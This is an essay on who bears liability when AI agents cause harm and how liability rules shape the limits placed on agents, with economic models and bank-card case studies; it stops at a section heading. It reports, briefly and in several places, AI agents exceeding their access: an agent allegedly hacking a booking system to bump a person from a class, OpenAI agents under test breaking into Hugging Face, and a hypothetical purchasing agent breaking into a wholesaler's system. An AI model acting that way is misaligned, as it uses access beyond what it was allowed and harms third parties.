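# Liability and the limits placed on AI agents: who pays for harm, and who can prevent it

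## AI agents, limits on their autonomy, and who may have to pay

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person can still decide whether to follow it, but an agent that makes the same mistake may already have placed the order or deleted the file. Who bears the resulting loss depends partly on liability, the legal responsibility to compensate for harm, and partly on contracts and insurance. Some losses stay with whoever suffered them.

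Those who expect to pay for an agent's mistakes have more reason to restrict what it may do than those who expect someone else to pay. The rules about who pays may therefore affect how much independence agents get.

### What an agent does, and how to gate it

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes agents as systems that pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". An agent is built around a model, the trained program that produces text. Ordinary software, called scaffolding, surrounds the model. When the model produces a request, such as to search a catalogue, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result, and the model then produces the next request. This loop runs until the task is finished or something stops it.

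Suppose a hotel uses an agent to restock its supplies. Each night the agent reads the stock records, works out what is running low, compares wholesalers' prices and orders towels, soap and coffee, usually without anyone checking.

A gate is any limit on what an agent may do without further permission. The bluntest gate is withholding a tool. If the scaffolding offers no way to pay invoices, the agent cannot pay one, however convincing it is. A spending limit, such as $500 an order or $3,000 a week, leaves the tool in place but caps the damage. A human approval requirement stops the agent at a chosen point until a person agrees. The hotel might want this for any supplier it has never used. A shut-off lets someone halt the agent in the middle of a task and cancel its passwords, but only after someone notices a problem, which may take longer at night.

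Governments have begun to recommend gates of this sort. In January 2026 Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced guidance for organisations that deploy agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists limits on an agent's autonomy and on its access to tools and data, along with checkpoints at which a human must approve. IMDA, the regulator that developed the guidance, ties an agent's risk to the range of actions it can take, how autonomous it is and whether anyone can reverse what it does. By that measure the hotel's agent is fairly low risk, at least while the wholesaler accepts returns. The risk would be higher if the agent had access to the guest mailing list, since nobody can unsend a message to 9,000 people.

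### The parties behind one order

Several businesses are involved when the agent orders the hotel's towels. The developer is the company that trains the model on which the agent runs, and a cloud host supplies the computers. The deployer is the business that configures the agent, connects it to other systems and puts it to work, here a firm that sells purchasing software to hotels. The user is the person who gives the agent its tasks, here a manager acting for the hotel. If the hotel had rented a model and built the ordering agent itself, it would be both deployer and user. Authors define these terms differently. Bengio and colleagues apply "AI developer" to any organisation that designs, builds or adapts a model or system, which would include the software firm.

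A third party is someone the agent harms who has no contract with those who built or ran it. For example, if towels have sold out and the agent gets into the wholesaler's order system and takes over a delivery meant for another hotel, that other hotel is a third party. In August 2026, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* described a similar, smaller case, in which an Australian asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class.

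If the hotel's agent orders 4,000 towels when the hotel needed 400, the manager may have typed only "stock up for the summer", the software firm may have configured the agent to favour bulk discounts, or the model may have misread a column. Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) frames such a dispute as a choice between two duties of care, the user's duty to give clearer instructions and the developer's duty to build an agent that can cope with vague ones. The brief also describes a "many hands" problem, in which so many firms contribute to an agent that a victim may struggle to prove that any one of them caused the harm.

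Bengio and colleagues reach a similar view and add further reasons. Harms are hard to trace to specific design choices, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk, and responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Researchers also cannot yet reliably explain why a model produced a given output. When several agents work together, it may be hard even to find the moment when things went wrong. Srinivasan (2026) argues on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, which a developer builds, a deployer integrates and a user directs, and that businesses have already moved beyond that arrangement. If the wholesaler also has an agent, and the two agents settle on 4,000 towels, responsibility has to be traced through two chains of developer, deployer and user.

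Some legal scholars are less troubled. A commentary from LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, expects harms from AI to be traceable, though not perfectly, to particular systems and to the people who develop and deploy them. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts need not always look inside the model and may, for example, infer fault from the fact that a driverless car ran a red light. These views conflict less with the more worried ones than they seem to, because they mostly address different questions. Finding out which agent ordered the towels is usually easy, since the order has an account name on it. It is harder to find out whether the model, the configuration or the instruction was to blame, and how the firms divide the bill depends on the answer.

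### How a loss reaches someone

An AI agent will not pay for the harm it causes, because it is not a legal person. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement deals with unintended harm. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafting, summarises its conclusions in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. Contracts will generally decide which firm in a supply chain bears a loss.

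If the sale stands, the hotel owes the wholesaler for 4,000 towels. At $5 each, the 3,600 it did not need cost $18,000. Whether the hotel can pass that loss to the software firm depends on their agreement, and whether the software firm can then pass it to the developer depends on a separate agreement between those two. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. A liability cap is a contract term that limits the total one party can recover from the other. If the hotel's agreement caps the software firm's liability at $5,000 and the towels cannot be returned, the hotel bears $13,000 of the loss, even if the software firm admits that the mistake was entirely its own. The law firm Ashurst counts indemnities and caps among the usual tools for moving risk up and down a supply chain. Risk can move down the chain when a customer promises to cover its supplier. Insurance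 can shift some losses to an insurer, which collects a premium and pays for specified losses if they occur.

The second hotel, which lost its delivery, has no contract with the software firm or the developer, so its main route against them is a claim in negligence, which is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. According to Whittaker, a claimant in England must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this failure caused a foreseeable harm. Courts judge reasonable care by looking at industry standards, academic research and official guidance, among other things, according to Interface. The required standard can therefore change. Once most firms have a spending limit, what is an extra precaution today could become the minimum a court expects.

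Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm whether or not it took reasonable care, so the victim doesn't have to prove what went wrong inside the software firm. Product liability, which holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products, is often strict. Legal systems differ on whether software that isn't part of a physical item counts as a product.

Regulators can also fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions under the European Union's AI Act, Axios notes. A fine does not compensate the second hotel, but a company deciding how tightly to restrict an agent has as much financial reason to avoid a fine as to avoid damages of the same amount.

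Often the victim bears the loss. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* says that under English law, the risk of harm that arises without fault typically "lies where it falls" unless a contract provides otherwise. Victims may also go uncompensated for practical reasons. Interface points out that people do not always know they have dealt with an agent, so they may never learn whom to blame. Others know, but find that a lawsuit would cost more than the loss, as it would over a place in a fitness class.

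### Why the question became urgent

Lawyers had all of these tools before agents existed. Axios reports that they have become more urgent because, by August 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were reaching more websites, accounts and other live systems. In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and more than a dozen state attorneys general then asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear answer to that question in the law.

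Who must pay for harm matters more if governments plan to rely on liability to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that by October the White House wanted to do this through lawsuits rather than new rules, while experts doubted that American law covered agents that go rogue. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) still saw essential gaps in December, especially for developers. The British taskforce is more confident, concluding that English common law can handle harm from AI, although it concedes that highly autonomous systems are among the hardest cases. Its conclusion is only that courts have the doctrines they need, and a given victim could still lose.

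### The claim that whoever pays will gate hardest

The thesis is that the party that pays for harm will place the strictest limits on an AI agent. Because it compares parties, it predicts that if the cost of surplus towels moved from the hotel to the software firm and nothing else changed, the software firm would tighten its limits and the hotel would relax its own.

For that to happen, the paying party must expect to lose more from the agent's mistakes than from gating. Most of the case for liability rests on this half of the thesis. Axios suggests that the prospect of paying may be one of the strongest incentives to prevent harm. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also hopes that liability can prevent harm but finds current law inadequate. The incentive applies to users as well as AI companies. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law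 and national security, argues that liability can deter people from carelessly using a product they know is dangerous.

The party also needs the means, the practical ability to impose a gate that would have prevented the harm. *AI Agents & Liability*, a 2024 position paper, addresses this by asking "Who is best able to prevent harms?" A party can easily have the motive without the means, or the means without the motive. The second hotel has good reason to want a limit on the first hotel's agent but no way to set one. The cloud host could probably cut the agent off in seconds, but if its contracts protect it from every claim, it has little reason to watch the agent.

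The thesis is that control follows liability, but much legal argument runs in the opposite direction. Interface proposes that liability should follow control, so that the user answers for a closely supervised agent and the developer for one that runs on its own. If both hold, liability can change who has control, which can in turn change who is liable. Human approval shows this most clearly. Interface suggests that a prompt or an override might return responsibility to a user who is able, and required, to step in. A software firm that fears a lawsuit could then add an approval button mainly to shift responsibility to the hotel's manager. The button would still limit what the agent can do alone, but whether it prevents any harm depends on whether the manager reads what is on the screen.

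Gates also slow useful work. If the agent places 40 orders a week and each approval takes three minutes, the hotel spends two hours a week approving orders, and it bought the agent to save that time. A deployer that insists on approvals may lose the hotel to a rival that does not. Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure among AI companies, where a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. So even a party with both the motive and the means to add gates will stop once the next one would cost more than the harm it is likely to prevent. It may stop sooner if buying insurance, raising its prices or negotiating an indemnity is cheaper than adding another gate.

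## How the prospect of paying damages leads a party to limit an agent

The claim that whoever pays for harm will limit an agent most strictly assumes that companies act at least partly for profit. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) takes this as a baseline, while accepting that companies also weigh ethics and reputation. Economists who study law have used the same assumption since the 1960s. Their models give fairly exact conditions under which the prospect of paying leads a company to set such limits, some of which are easy to miss.

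### When a gate pays for itself

Let H be the size of a possible harm, s the share of it that a party would bear, and q the probability that the party actually has to pay. The party gains from adding a gate when

s × q × (fall in the chance of harm) × H > the gate's cost to that party

Suppose the hotel's purchasing agent has a 2% chance each year of getting into a wholesaler's order system and scrambling deliveries to other hotels, which would cost those hotels a total of $1,000,000. Requiring a person's approval before the agent logs in anywhere new would cut the chance to 0.5%. This approval step costs $9,000 a year in staff time, and we assume for now that whoever adds it also pays for it. Lowering the chance of harm by 1.5 percentage points prevents an average of $15,000 of harm a year, so the step is worth its cost.

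Under strict liability, a party that bears the whole loss will add the step, because it spends $9,000 to save $15,000. If the software firm and the hotel split the damages equally, each would save only $7,500 by adding it, so neither will. Together they miss a net gain of $6,000 a year.

The saving is also $7,500 if one party bears the whole loss but only half of the victims recover anything (q = 0.5). In *Causation and Forseeability*, a survey of the economic literature, Ben-Shahar (1997) notes that liability deters less when some victims never sue. A party would add this step only if s × q exceeded 0.6. With a half share and even odds of having to pay, s × q is 0.25, and the party would add the step only if it cost less than $3,750. A liability cap lowers that figure further.

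A party in any of these positions would still add a cheap gate, such as a $3,000 list of permitted websites, if it gave the same protection. When liability is weak, parties drop the expensive gates first, often including those that take up people's time, such as approvals.

In terms of expected loss, a 2% chance of losing $1,000,000 is no worse than a certain bill for $20,000. A firm that could pay the damages but would be seriously weakened by them might spend more than $20,000 to avoid that risk. A firm might spend less if it would go bankrupt long before paying in full.

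### Negligence and the Hand test

Under a negligence rule, a party that took reasonable care pays nothing even when the harm occurs. In a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A party is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. If the precaution only lowers the probability, the comparison is between B and the reduction in P × L. A party is therefore careless if it leaves out an approval step that costs $9,000 and reduces expected harm by $15,000.

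Consider the software firm with its half share. Without the step, its expected bill is half of 2% of $1,000,000, or $10,000 a year. With the step its bill is zero, since the remaining 0.5% risk now falls on the other hotels. It saves $10,000 for $9,000 and adds the step, which it would not have done under strict liability with the same share. (This assumes that the hotel has done nothing. If the hotel may add the step itself, each firm has some reason to wait for the other.)

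The extra incentive arises because a firm that is slightly careless owes damages for all the harm, while one that is just careful enough owes nothing. Kahan (1989), in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule*, objected that this jump in liability should not exist, because a careless party owes only for harm that its carelessness caused. Ben-Shahar retells Kahan's example of a sports stadium with a 9-foot fence that should be 10 feet high. If a ball flies out at nine and a half feet and hurts somebody, the owner is liable, because a proper fence would have stopped it. The owner owes nothing if the ball flies out at 12 feet, because it would have cleared a proper fence too.

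The approval step would have stopped three out of four intrusions. On Kahan's view, a software firm that left it out owes its half share for those three and nothing for the fourth. Its expected bill is therefore $7,500 instead of $10,000, so it leaves the step out. The table gives the yearly saving from adding the step in this and other positions.

| The party's position | Strict liability | Negligence, if a careless party owes for all harm | Negligence, if it owes only for harm the step would have stopped |
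|---|---|---|---|
| Bears the whole loss, always has to pay | $15,000: adds it | $20,000: adds it | $15,000: adds it |
| Bears half, always has to pay | $7,500: does not | $10,000: adds it | $7,500: does not |
| Bears the whole loss, pays half the time | $7,500: does not | $10,000: adds it | $7,500: does not |
| Bears half, pays half the time | $3,750: does not | $5,000: does not | $3,750: does not |

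With Kahan's correction, negligence gives exactly the same savings as strict liability, so its apparent advantage in getting part-payers to add gates is gone.

Kahan's argument works only if the court can tell which harms the missing precaution would have stopped. A court can do this for a ball and a fence, but it is a good deal harder to say whether a busy hotel manager would have refused an agent's request to log in to an unfamiliar system. Ben-Shahar explains that many common law courts deal with such doubts by asking whether causation is more likely than not, then awarding everything or nothing. If the step would have stopped 75% of intrusions and nobody can tell which ones, the victims win every time, and the half-share firm's saving is back at $10,000. If it would have stopped only 40%, they lose every time, and the firm could leave out a worthwhile gate year after year without ever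 paying damages. The legal scholars Levmore and Farber call this problem "recurring misses".

Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice, under which a doctor whose mistake reduced a patient's chance of recovery pays for the lost chance. With the 40% gate, damages would be $400,000 per intrusion instead of nothing. With the approval step, they would fall from $1,000,000 to $750,000, which would cut the half-share firm's saving back to $7,500, and the firm would not add the gate. So a rule that helps victims with weak evidence can reduce the pressure on a firm when the evidence is strong. Hylton (2015), in *Causation and Care in Tort Law*, likewise concludes from a more general model that, once causation counts, negligence can produce too much care or too little, depending on the probabilities.

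### Sharing the bill

Splitting a loss weakens incentives in many other settings too. The tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) found that when team members share what they produce, they tend to free-ride, working less because colleagues receive part of the benefit.

The central theorem covers teams in which nobody can observe how hard each member works, so pay can depend only on the joint result. If such a team hands out exactly what it earns, no division of the money leads every member to put in the right amount of effort. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes that fills gaps in the original proof, gives a short proof for pay that varies smoothly with output. The right amount of effort is the point at which a little more would cost a member as much as it adds to the team's output.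 Members will work that hard only if they keep all of the last dollar their effort brings in, and two members cannot both keep all of the same dollar. Border's longer proof covers pay schemes with sudden jumps and uses much the same idea. When output falls, nobody knows who slacked, so everyone's pay has to fall by enough to deter each of them, and those cuts add up to more than the team has lost.

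Sharing damages weakens a firm's incentive to prevent harm, much as sharing output weakens the incentive to produce it. When n firms split a loss equally and each pays for its own gates, a firm will add a gate only if it prevents harm worth at least n times its cost. Suppose the developer, the cloud host, the software firm and the hotel each owed a quarter of the damages. The $9,000 approval step would have to prevent $36,000 of harm a year before any one of them would pay for it alone. Ben-Shahar reports a related finding by the economist Marino that when damages are divided by market share, a firm pays for all of its care but gets only part of the benefit. This problem shrinks as the firm's share grows and disappears for a monopoly.

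One solution is to drop the requirement that the payments add up to the loss. In Border's example, each team member receives a fixed bonus if the team reaches its target and nothing if it misses, even though this means throwing money away. For agents, the equivalent would be charging the software firm and the hotel $1,000,000 each for a $1,000,000 harm. Each could then save $15,000 a year. Fines on top of damages have a similar effect. Rasmusen (1987) opens a paper on the theorem with Mark Twain's explanation that France had so few railway accidents because somebody had to hang for each one.

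Negligence liability is another way to avoid the theorem's result, which depends on nobody being able to see what each member did. A court can usually find out whether an approval step was switched on, but will have much more trouble finding out how carefully the manager read the requests. Negligence liability should therefore be better at getting firms to install approval steps than at getting people to use them properly.

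### Bargaining around the rule

A simpler remedy is for the software firm and the hotel to agree to pay $4,500 each for the step, which saves each of them $7,500. A sentence in their existing contract might be enough.

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) built a general argument on bargains of this kind. In his example, a cattle-raiser's steers wander onto a neighbouring farm and eat crops worth $1 a ton. One steer destroys 1 ton a year, two destroy 3 tons, three destroy 6 and four destroy 10, so adding the third steer costs $3 in crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he keeps the third steer only if it brings in more than the extra $3 he has to pay. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it still costs him $3. The herd is therefore the same size under either rule. A fence costs $9 a year, so with a herd of four it is worth putting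 up whether the cattle-raiser or the farmer bears the $10 of damage.

If bargaining cost nothing, moving a loss from the hotel to the software firm would make the software firm poorer but would not change the agent's limits. This poses a problem for the claim that whoever pays will limit the agent most strictly.

Coase himself called the assumption that bargaining is free "very unrealistic". People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and then check that the other side is keeping to it. The approval step produces a net gain of $6,000 a year, which a few hours of lawyers' time could use up. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, adds that experiments have not supported Coase's reasoning very well, and that it fits AI particularly badly because agents are unpredictable. A hotel that can't predict how often its agent will break into something can't work out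 what the approval step is worth.

The other hotels, whose deliveries the agent might scramble, are in a much worse position to bargain. If the law left them with the loss, having the step in place would be worth up to $15,000 a year to them. But they would have to know in advance which of the many agents in use was going to cause trouble, find its owner and pool their money to pay for the step. Coase saw the same difficulty with factory smoke, which can affect so many people that private bargains become too expensive, and thought that government regulation might then do better. He added that regulation also costs money and that the best course is sometimes to do nothing. Without liability to third parties, the software firm and the hotel can reach an agreement that suits them both and ignores everyone else. Such liability puts the third parties' loss on one of the two firms, which gives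 them a reason to want the step, though they can still bargain over which of them adds it.

So the claim is weakest for losses that fall only on a business or its supplier, at least where the two can negotiate easily and know the risks. It is stronger for harm to outsiders.

### Putting the loss on the least-cost avoider

Where bargaining is too expensive, the law has to choose the right party to bear the loss at the outset. According to Ben-Shahar, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi concluded in 1970 that this should be the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Asking who caused the harm doesn't settle the choice, since the damage in Coase's example required both the cattle and the crops.

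The least-cost avoider may have nothing to do with the agent. Suppose the wholesaler could keep intruders out just as well by asking its customers for a second password, at a cost of $4,000 a year. The wholesaler would then be the least-cost avoider, and a $9,000 approval step on the hotel's agent would waste $5,000. A court that looked only at the hotel and the software firm would still find the step worthwhile under the Hand test, because $9,000 is less than $15,000. Liability can therefore lead a party to limit an agent even when a precaution elsewhere would cost less.

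Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, argued that courts should decide which party was better placed to weigh the harm against the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. That party then pays for the harm and makes its own decisions about precautions. The judge no longer has to decide, as under the Hand test, whether a particular precaution was worth its cost. This makes the test attractive for cases involving AI agents, because a judge with no technical background may be able to tell that the software firm knew more about the agent than the hotel did, without deciding whether the firm should have restricted logins.

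Giving the whole loss to one party also avoids the free-riding that comes with shared liability. Some scholars surveyed by Ben-Shahar suspect that, where safety research is needed, holding the firm best able to do it fully liable may work better than dividing liability by each firm's contribution to the harm. But the least-cost avoider can change from one kind of harm to the next. A hotel may be the least-cost avoider for a mistaken order of 4,000 towels, since its manager knows how many rooms there are, but it may be poorly placed to prevent a break-in.

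### How many agents to run

With the approval step in place, the agent still has a 0.5% chance each year of causing the $1,000,000 loss, an expected loss of $5,000 a year. Under negligence, the software firm and the hotel pay none of it, because they have been careful. If the software firm runs 1,000 such agents, it exposes strangers to $5 million of expected harm a year and has no financial reason to run fewer.

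*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) makes this argument about driving. Under a negligence rule, motorists who drive carefully owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, so they ignore the risk of accidents when deciding how much to drive, and make trips they hardly need. The same problem affects the prices businesses charge. Careful taxi drivers don't have to pay for accidents, so fares are too low, people take too many taxis and too many pedestrians get hurt. Under strict liability, fares would include the cost of accidents, and demand would fall. The price of the purchasing agent would likewise rise by about $5,000 a year, and hotels that gained less than that from having one would go back to ordering towels themselves.

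*Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, an article on the Hand test, argues that negligence liability gives people who already take reasonable care no incentive to choose a milder version of an activity, just as it gives them none to do less of it. Its examples of milder versions are compact cars and pet poodles. For AI agents, the milder version might be one that drafts orders for a person to send. If a hotel's fully automatic agent already counts as careful, the hotel would save nothing in damages by switching to one that only drafts orders.

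Strict liability has a matching weakness on the victims' side. If drivers pay for every accident in which the pedestrian was careful, pedestrians have no financial reason to walk less. Shavell proved that no rule that sets payments by the parties' care and the harm done can get both sides to choose the right amount of activity, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. Holmstrom's teams face a similar obstacle. The weakness may matter less for agents, at least when the victims are hotels that need deliveries anyway and can't tell which wholesaler's system an agent will get into next. Shavell concluded that strict liability is the better choice when getting injurers to cut back matters more than getting victims to.

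### Too many gates

Unlike in the cases so far, the party that adds a gate often doesn't pay for it, and then liability can lead to gates that do more harm than good. Suppose the developer is liable for the entire loss. It builds in an approval step that customers cannot turn off, which costs the developer almost nothing but takes up $20,000 a year of its customers' time. The developer saves $15,000 in damages and customers lose $20,000, for a net loss of $5,000. The gating inequality still holds for the developer because it includes only the developer's own cost.

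A strictly liable firm that has to pay for harm nobody could have prevented gains nothing by adding gates, since they would not reduce the damages. It may, however, decide that the whole business is no longer worth running and take the agent off the market without changing its permissions. Ben-Shahar notes that Shavell's later work describes liability this broad as "crushing".

Uncertainty about the legal standard can also lead a firm to add too many gates. If a firm that falls just short of reasonable care has to pay for all the harm, it will want a margin of safety. Under Kahan's correction, a firm that falls slightly short pays only for the few extra harms that result, so it has less reason to take excessive precautions.

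The usual answer to worries about a developer that restricts its agent too much is that customers can switch supplier. A rival could leave out the $20,000 approval step, raise its price by $15,000 to cover the additional damages, and still leave each customer $5,000 better off. With enough competition, the first developer would have to drop the step or lose its customers. Competition could also lead developers to provide the approval steps that are worth having. Shavell shows that when customers bear the harm themselves and know how risky each seller is, sellers take the right amount of care without any liability, because customers consider price and risk together.

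That result depends heavily on what customers know. In Shavell's example, a town's diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but can't tell which ones are safer. A restaurant that improved its hygiene couldn't charge more for its meals, so none would do it. Hotels choosing between agents may likewise be unable to tell which are more likely to cause a rare disaster. They should find wasted time easier to notice, since the manager has to click "approve" 40 times a week. The argument that customers will switch therefore seems more persuasive when an agent has too many approval gates than when it has too few, although a hotel with years of purchasing records in one firm's system may tolerate many unnecessary approvals before switching. Switching for either reason does little to protect strangers, whose losses don't affect the hotel's choice unless the law adds them to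 the price.

### Developers first, with an exception for informed users

Herbosch applies this theory to agents and concludes that the developer is usually the least-cost avoider. The developer chooses the training data, the model's design and the safeguards, and can spread the cost of all three over its customers through the price. Because models are complex and opaque, others would struggle to find a defect, let alone repair it. In a longer article, Herbosch favours strict liability for very complex systems such as self-driving cars, because even a conscientious developer cannot tell buyers everything that might go wrong.

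Most of these advantages concern how often the model makes mistakes. They are less useful for deciding who should limit a particular agent's logins or spending, since the business that configures the agent may know more about those than the developer does.

Herbosch separates harm to people who chose to use an agent from harm to people who didn't. A patient whose doctor relies on an AI agent to read scans may not know that the agent exists, and a cyclist cannot tell which cars are partly driving themselves. Leaving the loss with these people would prevent nothing, so they should have a claim against both the developer and the deployer. Shared liability can weaken each party's reason to take care if each expects the other to pay part of the damages. But Herbosch would hold the deployer to a standard of care instead of making it pay a fixed share regardless of its conduct. If a careless deployer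 paid for the harm it could have prevented and the developer paid for the rest, neither could count on the other to pay for its own carelessness. Courts might not keep to that division in practice.

Herbosch also gives a reason not to always charge developers for the full loss. Some of the benefits of agents go to people who never pay for them, such as future patients who gain from drugs that AI helped to discover. Developers who had to pay for all of the harm but could charge for only part of the benefit might give up on useful products. But reducing their liability would leave victims with more of the loss, so Herbosch suggests that society carry some of it, through subsidies or compulsory insurance.

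The exception is for users and deployers who understand what they are using. If a doctor knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on it alone to treat a patient, it makes little sense to hold only the developer responsible. The same goes for someone who replaces a lawyer with ChatGPT after explicit warnings against it. Herbosch argues that a user's responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed choice, and that in simple cases a deployer with all the relevant information could face something close to strict liability. This gives the developer a reason to publish the agent's failings, because each clear warning shifts some of the responsibility to the customer. If a hotel had read that its agent sometimes logs in where it shouldn't, and switched off the approval step anyway to save $9,000 a year, it would struggle to make the developer pay for the harm.

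## What happened when liability moved for bank cards, workplaces and cars

The worked examples so far assume that firms know how likely a loss is and calculate what it would cost them. Companies often don't, so a better test is what they did when a law, a court or an industry rule moved a loss onto them or took one away. This has happened to banks, shops, mine owners and hospitals, and is happening to carmakers now. None of these changes was an experiment, so other explanations are possible in every case.

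### Cash machines in America and Britain

In the early 1990s, American banks had to refund every transaction a customer disputed unless they could prove fraud by the customer. *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, traces this rule to a court case over a cash withdrawal that a customer said she had not made. The court believed her over the bank's experts, who had insisted that she must have made it, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, then imposed the rule. British banks had no such duty, and they told people who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them.

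Customers can keep their PINs secret, but most of the frauds Anderson collected came from mistakes and poor management inside the banks. Some were thefts by staff. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 employees that issued cards and PINs through its branches might expect about two such thefts every working day. The stolen cards tended to be used at machines near the victim's home, and English banks took this as evidence that the customer had been careless. British customers therefore often bore losses they could not have prevented.

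American banks, which had to pay refunds, invested more in encryption and video cameras, and Anderson gives the refund rule part of the credit. The rule also invited false claims, but these cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year. In Britain, dishonest bank staff knew they were unlikely to be caught. The banks had little reason to count complaints, and they kept no central record that could have revealed a pattern. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two in three million cash machine transactions. That figure rose in stages under pressure from a lawsuit to 1 in 34,000, about 44 times higher. Anderson's guess was 1 in 10,000.

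The customers suing the British banks had hired him as an expert, so he was not a neutral observer. The two countries also differ in many ways besides their refund rules. But *Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Schneier, 2005) describes the same pattern in the Netherlands, where banks could also pass the cost of fraud to customers and had too little incentive to secure their machines.

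American banks paid for fraud, but many still went without a safeguard that Visa and Mastercard expected their member banks to use. This was the security module, a computer in a safe that handles PINs so that the bank's own programmers never see them unencrypted. At least 1,000 American banks processed their own transactions, but salesmen told Anderson that only 300 of these processing centres had installed modules by late 1990. Some banks found them too expensive or too much trouble, and others were waiting for IBM to make one. The banks may have been sensibly saving money, since the sophisticated attacks that worried equipment makers were rare, or they may have been neglecting security.

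Anderson argues in *Liability and Computer Security* that many security systems exist at least as much to shed liability as to reduce risk, and that banks used theirs to move losses to customers. A PIN can do both, because it keeps thieves out and gives the bank grounds to say that whoever typed it must have been the customer. An approval button on an AI agent can likewise prevent harm and shift liability to the user who clicks it.

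### Chip cards and the shops that lacked readers

American card networks such as Visa and Mastercard moved a loss themselves, through their own rules and without a new law. Until October 2015, the bank that had issued a card generally paid when a criminal used a counterfeit copy of it in a shop. From that month the shop paid if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop had no terminal that could read the chip. If both sides had chip technology, or neither did, the bank still paid. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of the Federal Reserve, set out in 2025 how this worked and what followed. (Petrol stations got five more years.)

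The rule resembles negligence, but it replaces a court's judgment of what reasonable care would have been with a test of whether the shop has a chip terminal. A shop owner could therefore work out what to buy and know that buying it would end the liability.

Shops bought the terminals. In 2015 less than 5% of in-person card spending used a chip card in a chip reader, and by 2022 the share was nearly 90% for credit cards and ordinary debit cards. The deadline probably sped up the change, but it wasn't the only cause. Banks were issuing chip cards at the same time, and many other countries had already switched, often because their governments required it.

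The fraud figures are harder to interpret. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) covers the year after the switch. Counterfeit fraud fell from $3.05 billion in 2015 to $2.62 billion in 2016, and in-person card fraud of all kinds fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion. Over the same year, fraud on remote purchases, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so total card fraud increased. The Federal Reserve warned against inferring much from two years of data, but it thought chips had contributed to the change. Online shopping and the skill of online criminals were also growing.

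Over a longer period, the results differed by network. On the networks that grew out of cash machines, which usually ask for a PIN, counterfeit debit fraud fell from $3.20 per $10,000 of in-person spending in 2015 to $1.70 in 2021. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, which traditionally relied on a signature, it fell for two years and then returned to $9.10, almost exactly where it had started. In France and Australia, the figure was about 10 cents per $10,000.

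The Kansas City Fed analysis suggests one reason for the rebound. Criminals copy a card's data onto a fake card with a damaged chip, so that the terminal falls back to the magnetic stripe. If a shop has bought its terminal, the bank generally pays for this kind of fraud instead of the shop. A chip also doesn't stop someone from using a stolen card. Many other countries paired the chip with a PIN for that reason, but the big American networks kept signatures, then dropped those too in 2018. Losses from lost and stolen debit cards on these networks nearly tripled between 2015 and 2021, from $1.60 to $4.50 per $10,000.

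So the liability rule led to the adoption of the equipment it specified and little else. The card networks, which decide how customers must prove their identity, had put the losses on shops and banks and kept almost none. When the Federal Reserve calculated who absorbed debit card fraud losses in 2023, it assumed that the networks' share was negligible. The other parties' shares had changed a good deal since 2011.

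| Who absorbed debit card fraud losses | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that issued the cards | 59.8% | 28.3% |
| Shops and other merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Cardholders | under 1.8% | 21.8% |

These figures cover only issuers subject to a federal limit on card fees, so results for smaller banks may differ. Much of the merchants' increase comes from the growth of online shopping, where they already bore most of the fraud losses. Remote purchases, the kind an AI agent makes, accounted for 54.3% of debit fraud losses by 2023. The cardholders' increase is harder to explain. They bore 30.7% of counterfeit losses in 2023, although they can do very little about a fake card with a broken chip. Hayashi had already found their share surprising in the 2021 data, because neither the regulations nor the network rules had changed. Customers may have become slower to report fraud, or banks may have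 become stricter about refunds. If banks did become stricter, they have moved part of the loss back towards the arrangement that Anderson found in Britain.

### Workplaces

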